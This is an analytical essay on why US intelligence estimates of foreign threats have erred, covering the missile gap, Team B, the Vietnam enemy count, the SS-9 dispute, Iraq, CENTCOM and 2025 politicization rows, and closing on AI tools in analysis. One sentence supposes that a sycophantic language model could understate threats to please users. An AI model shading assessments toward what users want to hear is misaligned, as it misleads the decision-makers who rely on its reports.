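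Khrushchev supplied some of the assumptions. CIA's *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975) records his announcement on 5 February 1959 that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. He also bragged that Soviet factories turned out missiles like sausages. When his son asked why he exaggerated, he replied that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power, according to the Arms Control Association. Allen Dulles gave Senate aides a rule of thumb for such claims, in a meeting that a CIA lawyer wrote up in CIA's *Testimony for the Senate Aeronautical and Space Sciences Committee*. He found Khrushchev fairly accurate about present facts that were widely known in the Soviet Union, and fanciful about the future, though somewhat less so on weapons. The rule was little help with missile production, a present fact that few Soviet citizens could check.

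Supporters of worst-case estimating can also point to Cuba. In 1962 the agencies unanimously judged that Moscow probably would not put long-range missiles on the island, but U-2 flights then found medium-range missiles there. The agencies had underestimated the threat by estimating what Moscow was likely to do rather than the worst it might do.

Caution under secrecy doesn't explain the timing of the error. Garthoff notes that between October 1954 and March 1957 the agencies expected the first Soviet ICBMs to be ready in 1960 or 1961, which was close to the truth. The Soviet Union was no more open in those years than after Sputnik, yet the agencies brought the date forward to 1958 or 1959 only after the launch. Sputnik was real evidence of Soviet skill with rockets, but it was poor evidence of how many missiles Moscow would build.

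Garthoff also questions whether overestimating does as little harm as the estimators believed. They treated Soviet plans as fixed and seldom considered that Moscow might be reacting to American forces. If the United States builds missiles to match a threat that does not exist, its adversary may build more in response, making the false estimate partly true.

### Proving that a missile is not there

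One clear photograph of a launcher would have been enough to prove that the Soviet Union had deployed missiles, but the estimators searching for launch sites could not prove the opposite without photographs of every place in the country where a launcher could stand. The U-2 had photographed only part of it. Howard Stoertz, a CIA estimator who reviewed the episode in 1968, wrote that he and his colleagues decided they could not treat a lack of firm evidence of deployment as evidence that there was none. Generals at SAC used the same reasoning to argue that missiles could be hidden in monasteries.

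Failing to find launch sites can still be evidence against a high estimate, because a large force is harder to miss than a small one. Suppose aircraft have photographed 15 percent of the territory where launch sites could be, interpreters would recognize any site they saw, and the sites are scattered without regard to the flight paths. The chance of missing every one of *n* sites is then 0.85 to the power *n*. At four missiles to a site, a dozen missiles would need 3 sites, and the chance of missing them all is 61 percent. A hundred missiles would need 25 sites, and the chance falls to less than 2 percent. Under these assumptions, photographs that show no sites are strong evidence against a hundred missiles but only weak evidence against a dozen.

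In the real case, the Soviets could disguise a site or build it where aircraft did not go, although flight planners tried to photograph the most likely places first. An analyst could still have lowered the top of the range without claiming that the true number was zero.

CIA analysts did learn from the absence of evidence. In an interview for the WGBH television history *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Stoertz recalled that long pauses and some failures in Soviet testing helped them rule out a crash programme. But they lowered their estimates gradually, and the Air Force took the same pause in testing to mean that the missile worked and was already going into service.

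### Gates changes the yardstick

Until January 1960, the missile figures that Congress heard were estimates of Soviet capability. In 1959 Neil McElroy, then Secretary of Defense, told Congress that the Soviet Union could have three times as many ICBMs as the United States in the early 1960s if it built all it could. His successor, Thomas Gates, changed the basis of the comparison on 13 January 1960. He explained that earlier figures "dealt with the theoretical Soviet capability" and that the new estimate gave what the Soviet Union "probably will do" (House Appropriations Committee, *Department of Defense Appropriations for 1961*, 1960).

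Gates expected the Soviet Union to have "a moderate numerical superiority" in missiles at times over the next three years, with the difference greatest around 1962. He denied that there would be a "deterrent gap", because he thought the United States could retaliate even after a surprise attack with every Soviet missile. George Mahon, the subcommittee's chairman, asked several times for the new ratio, but Gates would not give it in public. He later wrote only that the Soviet lead would be smaller than previously estimated. Time magazine put the revised forecast for mid-1963 at 400 to 500 Soviet missiles against 200 to 250 American ones, which was still a gap of about two to one.

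At the same hearing General Nathan Twining, who had led the Air Force until 1957 and was now chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained about Americans who dwelt on their country's military weakness. "We are prone to do this at times, because it gets us more money," he told the subcommittee.

The Senate had not yet confirmed Gates. Rovere (1960) reported in *The Missile Gap*, a dispatch for a British magazine, that Senate Democrats talked of delaying the confirmation until Gates showed that the new method was not a political instrument. Someone then persuaded Lyndon Johnson that the estimate was objective, and within hours the Senate confirmed Gates unanimously.

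The quarrel continued on 27 January, when Senator Symington accused the administration of misleading the public. "Intelligence books have been juggled so the budget books may be balanced," he said (Phillips, 1960, *Soviet Power Data Juggled to Balance Budget, Symington Says*). He said the new figures were as much as 50 percent lower than the old ones, and he cited McElroy's warning that it would be very dangerous to plan on anything less than Soviet capability. Symington had long thought the estimates too low. In his *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower*, he had complained that the CIA "vastly understates Soviet testing", although the CIA figures he was criticizing projected 500 operational Soviet missiles within a few years. Johnson also brought Gates before his own inquiry on 16 March (Senate Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee, 1960, *Investigation of Key Aspects of Space,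 Missiles and Other Defense Programs*).

In private, the estimators admitted how little they knew. A week after Gates's testimony, Dulles and his staff met the Senate aides. One aide asked whether they had any information on launching sites, and Dulles said they did not. Another kept asking for a margin of error, and the estimators told him it would be extremely difficult to give one because their figures involved so much judgment.

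The new yardstick did not make the estimate accurate. People in Washington spent the winter arguing about whether the new range was suspiciously low, when even its bottom figure for mid-1961 was 35 times the actual number of launchers. The agencies presented the likely estimate as what they expected to happen, so a reader would have had no reason to discount it for caution. If caution raised the number, it did so through the agencies' assumptions about Soviet aims. With a declared safety margin, readers would also have seen a lower central figure, but the agencies did not give one.

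### The same evidence in London

The British estimates provide a natural experiment because, between 1957 and 1961, British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence on Soviet missiles as the Americans did, and perhaps exactly the same. They heard the same boasts from Khrushchev and also struggled with Soviet secrecy. *Living in the Shadow*, a thesis on British intelligence about Soviet bombers and missiles, describes serious problems in collecting evidence and explains how much the West learned from Germans returning from captivity in the Soviet Union.

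London's estimates of the Soviet ICBM force were nevertheless more accurate than Washington's. But British estimates of medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Britain from Soviet territory but not the United States, were relatively poor for most of the period. This pattern appears to result from the different assumptions that British and American analysts brought to the evidence, and from some conservatism in both intelligence establishments.

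American analysts also underestimated the Soviet Union's shorter-range missiles. In February 1960 they expected it to deploy 250 launchers and then stop. By Garthoff's figures, it had 709 by 1964. The agencies had made a similar mistake with medium bombers, expecting about 700 when the Soviet Union built more than twice as many. Garthoff blames "mirror-imaging", the habit of assuming that an adversary sees its needs as one's own country would. American estimators thought of Europe and Asia as peripheral theatres, so they could not see why Moscow would spend so much on them. But Soviet planners saw the NATO and American nuclear forces based nearby as an immediate danger.

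Secrecy alone should have raised estimates in London as well as Washington, and for medium-range missiles as well as ICBMs, but it did not. A better version of the argument is that analysts estimate high when the hidden weapon could destroy their own country. American estimates fit this version, since they were high for missiles that could reach the United States and low for those that could not. They fit the budget explanation equally well, because Soviet ICBMs were the best argument for building American ones. The British comparison can't show which explanation is right, because Britain had less to fear from Soviet ICBMs than the United States did and also had no ICBM force to pay for. It does suggest that the evidence was so thin that estimates depended heavily on the analysts' assumptions.

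### When the estimates ran low

In his 1974 article *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had worked at RAND, compared the forecasts of Soviet forces that secretaries of defense had given Congress since the early 1960s with the forces that the Soviet Union later deployed. He argued that the forecasts had usually been too low, which challenged critics of the Pentagon, who often assumed that it always exaggerated.

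The National Intelligence Estimates of those years bear him out on ICBMs. Garthoff gives these forecasts and the later counts:

| Year of estimate | Forecast of Soviet ICBMs | Actual number | Shortfall from top of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 | 158 |
| 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 | 671 |
| 1965 | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 | 571 |
| 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 | 601 |
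| 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 | 401 |

Forecasts for the next year or two were generally accurate, because satellites could now photograph launch sites under construction. The agencies went wrong on later years, when they had to judge how large a force Moscow wanted. They assumed that Soviet leaders would be content with a satisfactory deterrent and would not try to match the American total. Garthoff finds this assumption hard to understand, since the United States also wanted a deterrent and was building more than 1,000 ICBMs.

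These errors count against the view that high estimates come from caution. Soviet intentions were still secret in 1964, and missing a large missile force would have been dangerous, but the agencies' estimates were too low. The errors also count against the budget explanation. In 1964 the Air Force dissented with a higher forecast for mid-1970, as its interests would suggest, but its range was only 600 to 900, and the top of that range was 471 below the actual number.

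Wohlstetter's argument weakens the claim that American intelligence had a permanent upward bias, though it does not excuse the estimates of the 1950s. Over the two decades, forecasts of Soviet ICBMs were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. In each period most of the agencies shared a belief about what Moscow wanted, and when that belief was wrong, so were their forecasts. This pattern looks more like honest error than consistent caution or inflation, but it does not explain why the Air Force's estimate was so much higher than the others in 1960.

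### Team B

By the mid-1970s the low forecasts had made some officials suspicious of the CIA. Hard-line members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, thought the 1974 and 1975 estimates were complacent about Soviet forces and aims. They proposed that a group of more sceptical outsiders should see the same secret data as the official estimators, criticize the official estimate and write a competing one. William Colby, the CIA's director, turned the idea down, but his successor, George Bush, accepted it in 1976.

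The outsiders became known as Team B. Two smaller panels dealt with missile accuracy and air defence, but the name usually refers to the panel on Soviet strategic objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led that panel, and its members and advisers included Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense; Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency; and Paul Wolfowitz, then an arms-control official. They worked through the summer and autumn while the agencies drafted that year's estimate, NIE 11-3/8-76.

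Team B's main claim was that the Soviet Union was not seeking parity or a stable balance. According to its report, Soviet leaders were preparing for a third world war "as if it were unavoidable" and might expect to gain enough military superiority within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly. The panel also rejected the idea that civilian economic needs would restrain Soviet weapons programmes.

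Several of its claims concerned weapons, and Garthoff checks these against what happened:

| Subject | Team B in 1976 | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire, a medium bomber | 500 by 1984 | 235 |
| Mobile defence against missiles | The Soviet Union would field one | It fielded none |
| SS-16, a mobile ICBM | Criticized the official forecast of a small programme | No deployment |
| SS-20, an intermediate-range missile | Possible upgrading to an ICBM was a "serious concern" | No upgrades |
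| Military effort | An intense build-up, free of economic limits | Moscow had just cut the rate of spending and did not raise it for nine years |

The Backfire forecast was too high by 265 aircraft, or 113 percent. Garthoff also reports that Team B overestimated the accuracy of two large Soviet ICBMs and the range of the Backfire. He concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate proved wrong, and that the errors always overstated the danger.

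One of Team B's arguments repeated the logic of the missile search. American intelligence had found no sign that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without sound. Team B considered this lack of evidence ominous, so no finding could have lowered its estimate.

Team B's defenders, including Pipes in *Commentary* in 1986, reply that its task was to explain Soviet aims and that critics are wrong to judge it by bomber numbers. Pipes thought CIA analysts had mirror-imaged, crediting Soviet leaders with American ideas about deterrence when Soviet military writers treated nuclear war as something a country could fight and win. The forecasts of the 1960s also support the defenders, since the agencies had recently underestimated Soviet missiles for several years by assuming modest aims. Garthoff, who had worked on estimates at the CIA and later on arms-control talks, was not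 neutral about a panel that attacked both.

The reply is strongest as a criticism of the CIA's earlier assumptions. It is a weaker defense of Team B's own conclusions, because the panel did make forecasts about weapons and used the supposed build-up as evidence of Soviet aims. The record on those aims is less clear. Garthoff finds no evidence that Soviet leaders ever believed they could gain the superiority needed to survive and win a nuclear war, but he accepts that intelligence could not settle the question then and still can't fully settle it. Ten years after the report, the Soviet Union was weakening and Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing radical disarmament.

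The sponsors chose the panel for its scepticism about the official view, so a higher estimate was the likely result. Rovner goes further and treats the episode as a case of politicization by the Ford administration. A fairer test would have included another panel to argue that the official estimate was too high, as Garthoff believes it generally was in this period.

### Five years from a decision

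The same kind of argument returned after the Cold War. In 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary, examined the missile threat to the United States. It judged that North Korea and Iran could do serious damage to the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten, and it warned that Washington might not know when they had decided. The Arms Control Association summarizes the conclusion less carefully, saying that several emerging missile states could develop and deploy ICBMs within five years.

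None of the three countries had an ICBM in service five years later. North Korea fired a three-stage rocket in August 1998, within weeks of the commission's report. The launch seemed to vindicate the commission, but the rocket failed to put its satellite into orbit. North Korea then paused its long-range tests until 2006, when the next one also failed. It first flew an ICBM successfully in 2017. Iran put a small satellite into orbit in 2009 but had not tested an ICBM by the end of 2010. The American invasion in 2003 ended any chance of Iraq building one.

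The claim was wrong as a forecast for 2003, and for North Korea it was early by about 14 years. It is much harder to test as a capability estimate, because the five years begin with a decision that outsiders may not be able to see. A defender of the claim can always say that the country had not yet decided. American estimates of the late 1940s had a similar feature. Garthoff describes a series of worst-case judgments that kept placing the moment of greatest Soviet capability a year and a half to two years ahead as the years passed.

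In 1999 the intelligence agencies answered the commission with an estimate that covered both what was possible and what was likely. Thielmann, in the Arms Control Association's account, objects that the worst case still came first. The opening points included a warning that Iran could test an ICBM in the second half of the next decade if it had Russian help. The word "could" was accurate, but a hurried reader would have read about the most alarming possibility before learning how likely the agencies thought it was.

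## The view that political leaders and commanders set the direction

In the autumn of 1967 the US military command in Vietnam insisted that it faced fewer than 300,000 enemy fighters, while the CIA thought the number was nearer 500,000. Neither budget interest nor caution explains the military's low figure, since an army that wants more money should report a large enemy, and so should a careful analyst who cannot see most of the enemy's forces. Rovner explains such cases by looking at the leaders who use estimates rather than the people who write them. He argues that leaders who have publicly committed to a disputed policy press the intelligence agencies to agree with it, which can make the reported threat larger or smaller.

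### Why leaders press when they could ignore

A president does not have to read an intelligence estimate, let alone follow it, and he risks a scandal if he tries to change one. Rovner wanted to know why any leader would bother. His answer, which he calls the oversell model, has five steps:

1. A leader commits himself in public to a specific policy, so that changing course would make him look weak.
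2. A group with the power to defeat the policy or end his career begins to oppose it. Rovner calls this a critical constituency. It may be the voters, the leader's own party, the legislature or a single-issue campaign.
3. The leader tries to overcome the opposition by showing that the whole national security establishment agrees with him.
4. He needs the intelligence agencies in particular, because they hold secrets that critics cannot check and have a reputation for staying out of politics.
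5. If the agencies disagree, ignoring them is no longer safe, since opponents may learn of the disagreement and use it. He therefore presses them to change the estimate.

The model requires both the commitment and the opposition, because a leader who has promised nothing can still change his mind, and one without serious opponents can tolerate an awkward estimate. Rovner also predicts that leaders will intervene more directly when the promise is more specific and the controversy fiercer, because hints take time to work. He expects them not to pack the agencies with friendly officials while the public is watching.

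Pressure on analysts is often hard to tell from ordinary management. In the 1980s Robert Gates, a deputy director at the CIA, edited analysts' drafts closely and sent them back for more work. He said he was demanding rigour, but some analysts believed he would pass on only hawkish estimates. The best evidence for this view therefore comes from disputes where someone recorded a specific request and the reason for it.

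The missile gap, which is not among Rovner's cases, fits the model badly. The Eisenhower administration was defending its military budget against Senate Democrats, so we would expect it to press for a low estimate of Soviet missiles, as Senator Symington accused it of doing. But even the low end of the agencies' range was far too high, and the model does not explain why.

### Counting the enemy in Vietnam

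Vietnam is a better test because the same president behaved in two different ways. In 1964 Lyndon Johnson asked for an analysis of the case for intervening. The CIA's Board of National Estimates rejected the domino theory, which held that if South Vietnam fell to communism, its neighbours would follow. This contradicted the main argument for American policy, but the White House simply ignored it. Johnson had not yet committed to a specific military plan, and a Gallup poll early that year found that only 37 percent of Americans gave Vietnam more than fleeting attention.

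By 1967 Johnson had committed himself to a strategy of attrition, which meant killing or otherwise removing enemy fighters faster than North Vietnam and the Vietcong, the communist guerrillas in the South, could replace them. Officials called the moment when losses overtook recruitment the "crossover point" and told the public it was near. Johnson also faced a large antiwar movement, a restless Congress and a divided party. A much higher enemy count would have made the crossover point look far away.

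The two sides disagreed mainly about whom to count. The military command wanted to leave out the part-time village defence forces and the political organizers, arguing that they had no combat role. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst who had worked through captured documents, replied that part-time fighters laid the booby traps that caused a fifth of American casualties, and that they supplied replacements for the full-time guerrillas.

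The first draft of the estimate, in June 1967, followed the CIA and gave a range of 460,000 to 570,000. The Defense Intelligence Agency, whose figures matched the command's, held to 296,000. In August the two sides tried listing the disputed groups separately:

| | Military command | CIA |
|---|---|---|
| North Vietnamese regulars and full-time Vietcong | 121,000 | 121,000 |
| Administrative services | 40,000 | 60,000 |
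| Guerrillas | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| Part-time defence forces | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Political organizers | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Total | 431,000 | 491,000 |

They were now only 60,000 apart, and they agreed exactly on the size of the disputed groups. The compromise failed anyway, because the White House and the generals wanted a single figure. General Creighton Abrams warned in a cable that reporters would seize on the higher total. "We have been projecting an image of success over the recent months," he wrote. At a conference in Saigon in September, George Carver, who led the CIA's delegation, reported that the command was "stonewalling, obviously under orders" to keep the total below 300,000. Within days, after receiving a cable from Richard Helms, the CIA's director, Carver accepted the command's terms. Helms later said that he did not recall ordering Carver to strike a bargain, but that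 Carver already knew he thought they had to agree on figures and that it didn't matter which.

The final estimate, in November, put the enemy at 223,000 to 248,000. It described the part-time groups without giving a number for them, and the CIA did not dissent in a footnote. The new range was close to the 221,000 that the command had given in August for the first three rows of the table. Most of the drop therefore came from leaving out 210,000 people whom both sides had counted.

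Leaving part-time fighters out of a count of soldiers was defensible, but according to Rovner, the estimate included them in its total of 170,000 enemy casualties. Those losses equal 69 to 76 percent of the estimate's final range for enemy strength, but only 39 percent of the command's August total. Counting part-time fighters only when they became casualties made the crossover point look much closer than a consistent count would have.

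The political scientist James Wirtz denies that this was politicization. He thinks the CIA's methods were poor and its count largely wrong, and that counting the enemy was properly the military's job. He also argues that a White House determined to dictate the number would hardly have let the agencies spend a summer debating it at conferences. Rovner answers that an administration that only wanted a sound estimate would have accepted the August version, which showed both counts and why they differed.

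Wirtz may be right about the CIA's number, but Rovner better explains how the agencies settled on the final one. Colonel Gains Hawkins, who was responsible for the command's count, told Adams that he thought the CIA was basically correct but that he was bound by a "command position" against going above 300,000. When staff gave the commander, General William Westmoreland, studies pointing to a higher total, he asked what he would tell Congress, the press and the president. These are signs that the estimate was deliberately distorted, because the people who did the counting believed a different number from the one they defended.

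It is less clear who pushed the estimate down. Rovner found no evidence that Johnson pressured Helms. Robert Komer, a Johnson aide who ran the programme to win over the countryside, told Carver that the CIA's count "would produce a politically unacceptable total". But the ceiling of 300,000 came from the military command. Westmoreland and Johnson had staked their reputations on the same strategy, so the case cannot show whether the president's commitment or the general's mattered more.

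### The paragraph cut from the SS-9 estimate

Richard Nixon took office in 1969 with a grudge against the CIA, which he suspected of encouraging the missile-gap story to help John Kennedy beat him in 1960. At first he had little to do with the agency, but this changed after 14 March, when he announced Safeguard, a system of interceptors to protect American Minuteman missile silos from Soviet attack.

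The case for Safeguard depended on the SS-9, a very large Soviet ICBM. If each SS-9 carried several warheads that could be aimed at separate targets, fairly few missiles might destroy most of the Minuteman force. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, told the Senate there was "no question" that the Soviet Union wanted a first-strike capability. The CIA's specialists thought the SS-9 could release several warheads but could not aim them separately. The standing intelligence estimate was that Moscow was not seeking a first-strike capability.

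The Senate was almost evenly split on Safeguard, so the disagreement mattered. Senator William Fulbright, who opposed the system, complained that what Helms had told him in private "sure didn't sound like" what Laird was saying (Warner 2019, *Politicization and Advantage*, an article in the CIA's journal). Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, repeatedly told intelligence officials that they were undermining the president. On 6 August the Senate approved the first phase of Safeguard by the vice president's casting vote. That paid for two of the twelve planned sites, and the administration still had to win over sceptics to get the rest.

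Later that month, the draft of the annual estimate on Soviet strategic forces called it "highly unlikely" that Moscow would try for a first-strike capability in the period covered. An assistant to Laird asked Helms to remove the paragraph because "it contradicted the public position of the Secretary". Laird then demanded the cut in person, and Helms made it. The published text said instead that Soviet marshals and political leaders "would like to have a substantial edge". The State Department's intelligence bureau restored the original judgment as a footnote. The Soviet Union did not definitively deploy an ICBM with separately aimed warheads until 1975.

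This case is better evidence for Rovner than the Vietnam dispute is, because we know the original wording, the request, the reason for it and the result. Budget rivalry among the services explains it poorly. When the Johnson administration was planning missile defences, the Air Force did not want Army interceptors guarding its silos, and the Joint Chiefs agreed to oppose any system that protected missiles but not cities. The demand for a more alarming estimate came from civilians who had promised a particular system.

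Laird still had reasonable grounds for worry. A contractor's analysis of Soviet tests suggested that the SS-9's warheads landed in a pattern resembling the layout of some Minuteman silos. In June 1969 Nixon also complained, correctly, that the agencies had underestimated Soviet deployments for several years. Laird could have cited either point to ask for a review. But his assistant's stated reason was that the paragraph contradicted Laird's earlier public statements, which is not evidence about Soviet intentions.

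Nixon thought the analysts were the ones bending intelligence, to suit their own liberal views. Warner finds one dispute in which he was partly right. From 1965, CIA economists argued that North Vietnam was not moving arms through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville, and they held to this view as contrary evidence accumulated. They conceded only in mid-1970, when the officers who had overthrown Cambodia's ruler supplied proof. A CIA historian later interviewed those involved and found that some had been determined not to give the Pentagon an excuse to extend the war into Cambodia. These analysts went against the president's wishes by playing down a threat, a case the oversell model does not cover. Rovner accepts that analysts can politicize their own work, but he focuses on leaders because they have more power.

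### The Air Force's footnote on Iraq

In October 2002, with the Bush administration publicly committed to confronting Saddam Hussein, U.S. intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. One of its alarming claims was that Iraq was developing drones probably intended to deliver biological agents. Air Force intelligence dissented, arguing that the new drone's small size suggested it was mainly for reconnaissance, although any such aircraft could in principle carry a biological agent.

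The Air Force, which had dissented in 1960 in favour of a higher estimate of the Soviet threat, argued in its 2002 dissent for a lower estimate of the threat from Iraqi drones. Its knowledge of aircraft could explain this position, and so could the fact that it had no obvious programme that depended on Iraqi drones. Its footnote also shows that an agency could still put a disagreement on record, which the CIA had failed to do in 1967.

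It is harder to say whether leaders distorted the rest of the estimate. The historian John Prados noticed that the CIA's language about Iraq became much more ominous after 2001 although the agency had little new information, and he concluded that officials must have applied pressure. Rovner suggests that analysts could have made the same judgement about Iraq without pressure from above. United Nations inspectors had left the country in 1998, so analysts had to guess at its weapons from Saddam's past behaviour, which was bad.

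The mistake over Iraq may have pushed later threat estimates lower. In 2007 the agencies judged that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme four years earlier. According to Warner, George W. Bush wondered whether they were trying so hard not to repeat the Iraq error that they had underestimated Iran.

### Good news from Central Command

In 2015 intelligence analysts at US Central Command, which was directing the war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, complained that senior officers had altered their assessments. They said the changes played down the group's strength, according to AFP's *Pentagon report says intel not falsified in anti-IS fight* (2017). Two official investigations followed.

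A House Joint Task Force reported first, in 2016. It found that changes to the structure and management of the command's intelligence directorate, starting in mid-2014, had led to products inconsistent with the judgments of many senior career analysts. In passages that HSToday quotes, the task force called the command's intelligence "significantly more optimistic" than that of other agencies and "typically more optimistic than actual events warranted".

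The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* followed in January 2017. Cronk reports, in *DoD Investigation Finds No Evidence of False Intelligence Reporting*, that a team of 30 conducted more than 150 interviews with 120 witnesses and could not substantiate the charge that senior officials had falsified intelligence. Fine, then acting inspector general, told Congress in *Department of Defense Office of Inspector General Report of Investigation* (2017) that officials were also accused of distorting, delaying or suppressing intelligence. According to Courthouse News, he said that very few witnesses alleged falsification, and that neither they nor his team identified a product containing untrue facts or analysis. He added that the products should still have been better, and his office made 29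 recommendations on matters such as feedback and communication.

The Washington Times (2017) adds that the investigators found no deliberate distortion by senior officials to make the war look more successful. But it reports that about half of the command's analysts in Florida believed there had been some. That figure shows how badly trust had broken down, but an analyst can believe a superior distorted a report when the superior only disagreed with it.

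The two investigations are compatible because they examined different things. The inspector general looked mainly for misconduct and falsehood, but a report can be too optimistic without either if its author puts the encouraging facts first and leaves out some of the others. The task force compared the command's reports with those of other agencies and with later events, which is close to calculating a signed error. However, it relied on selected case studies, and its results are also consistent with sincere optimism among officers who believed in their campaign.

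The commands in Vietnam and Iraq were already fighting and had to show that they were winning, so a large or growing enemy would have counted against them. The Air Force of 1960 was asking Congress for missiles that it did not yet have, and a large enemy was its best argument. We should therefore expect a service to exaggerate a threat when it is asking for forces and to play one down when it is reporting on its own success. Someone who checked only for overestimates would miss the underestimates, including those from a sycophantic language model, since some users want to hear that the enemy is weak.

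Not every wartime commander wants to look close to victory. Early in the American Civil War, General George McClellan was reluctant to attack a Confederate army much smaller than his own. His intelligence chief, Allan Pinkerton, kept raising his estimates of its size, which supported McClellan's caution. Rovner notes that Pinkerton may have hoped to rise in politics with McClellan, but also that his counting method was badly flawed, so the overestimates may have been honest mistakes.

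### The removals of 2025

The dispute over who politicizes intelligence became much more public in Donald Trump's second term. In February 2025 the National Intelligence Council, which prepares joint assessments for US intelligence agencies, completed one on the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua at the White House's request. The council judged that the Venezuelan government was probably not directing the gang's activities in the United States. The administration was arguing the opposite so that it could use the Alien Enemies Act, which gives the president special powers over citizens of a hostile country.

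Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty*, a critical account by a former supervisor of CIA analysts, reports that the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence (DNI), next told the council's leaders to revise the assessment so that nobody could use it "against the DNI or POTUS" (the president). By its account, the revised version, finished in early April, had softer language but kept the main judgment. It became public in early May, and within days Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair and his deputy.

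Tompkins's *Addressing Politicization in Intelligence* reports that Gabbard's office called the dismissals necessary "to end the weaponization and politicization of the intelligence community". Her deputy chief of staff said that the two officials were "Biden holdovers" who had politicized intelligence, and Gabbard also accused whoever had leaked the original assessment to the press of politicizing intelligence. Veteran intelligence officials whom Tompkins quotes made the same accusation against the administration, saying that the council had "refused a nakedly political request" and that its leaders had lost their jobs for it.

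Officials sometimes slant their work to obstruct a policy, as the Sihanoukville dispute shows, so the administration's charge could have been true. But its public statements addressed the motives of the people it removed and did not identify a mistake in the assessment. The revision that Gabbard's own office requested had also left the main judgment in place. On this evidence, the critics have the stronger case about the request to revise, but the two officials' motives remain unsettled.

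The episode supports part of the oversell model. The administration had publicly committed itself to a disputed policy, and officials asked for changes when an assessment undercut it. The pressure was to describe a larger threat, since a gang directed by a foreign government is more dangerous than one acting alone. Rovner's prediction about appointments was less accurate. He expected leaders to avoid replacing intelligence officials while the public was watching, because it would look like manipulation, but Gabbard replaced officials within days of the assessment's release and her staff defended the move on social media. The political damage that he thought would deter leaders may be small when their supporters already distrust the agencies.

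A second dispute, over Iran in June 2025, was partly about the difference between capability and likelihood. The agencies had said in March that Iran was not trying to build a nuclear weapon. After Trump rejected this assessment, Gabbard said that people had taken it out of context and that Iran could produce a weapon "within weeks to months". Both statements might have been true, since the March assessment described what Iran was doing and Gabbard described what it could do. The senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee saw a change of position and said he was very worried about political interference.

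Tompkins, an intelligence coordinator at a federal energy regulator, takes no side in these disputes. He argues that suspicion of bias does damage even when an estimate is sound, because suspicious readers can dismiss whatever they dislike. He also doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between serving a customer and flattering one. In his reading, which he admits is anecdotal, the agencies' annual threat assessments over fifteen years gave more or less space to climate change and immigration depending on what the administration of the day wanted to hear about, though their conclusions did not reverse.

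Curlee (2026), in the July article *What They Want to Hear*, contends that intelligence officers are learning from firings and withdrawn security clearances that only silence will protect their jobs. This would be hard to prove, because nobody can compare a published estimate with a dissent that an analyst decided not to write. Just Security suggests watching whether footnotes and other formal ways of disagreeing fall out of use. A decline in footnotes would still be ambiguous, since agencies also file fewer when they agree. The Vietnam estimate of November 1967, for example, would have looked like agreement to an outsider.

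## The view that AI systems would inflate in the same way

On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he also mentioned more than 300 AI projects from the previous year and a plan to build AI "coworkers" into analysts' software. They would help draft key judgments (the main conclusions of an assessment) and compare drafts with the agency's analytic standards, but they "won't do the thinking".

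Accounts of the speech differ on how much the AI did. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says the report involved no humans and that the assistants will be on every analytic platform within two years. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* calls the report fully autonomous, but adds that Ellis expects humans to keep making the important decisions. None of the three accounts says what the report was about, so it could have been a digest of foreign news or a judgment about a missile force.

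Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, was more sceptical that November. He praised AI for recognizing targets but said that automated analysis in the intelligence agencies "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). He and Ellis may both be right, because Damchik regards analysis as partly an art, and a system can write a report without practising that art.

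### Drafting, classifying and forecasting

An AI system might draft, classify or forecast in a threat assessment, and each job can go wrong in its own way. A system that drafts prose from evidence can exaggerate by dropping a doubt or putting the frightening fact first. A system that classifies can mistake a barn for a launcher. A system that forecasts can give a number or a probability that is too high. These errors can add up, since a forecast may start from a classifier's count and a draft may then repeat the forecast.

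AI drafting tools are already widespread. GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's portal for commercial AI models, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). At the end of August, the Pentagon also approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The number of users doesn't show how many of them write about foreign threats with these tools. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which analyses foreign militaries for the Pentagon, is a more relevant example. One of its advisers discussed using AI to sift through tens of millions of pieces of data and the need to automate sending out the resulting reports (Edwards, 2026, *DIA Expands AI, OSINT Efforts for Cyber Intelligence Missions*).

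The main system for classification is Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), it now scans satellite feeds for troop movements and targets. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that Maven's users grew from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 by September, and that it helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. These numbers show how fast and how widely the military uses Maven, but not how often it is wrong.

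There is much less public evidence of forecasting. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, writes that intelligence agencies will need to provide machine-assisted forecasting, among other things. *AI for Military Decision Making*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an AI system may predict war poorly because it has so little data on war to learn from.

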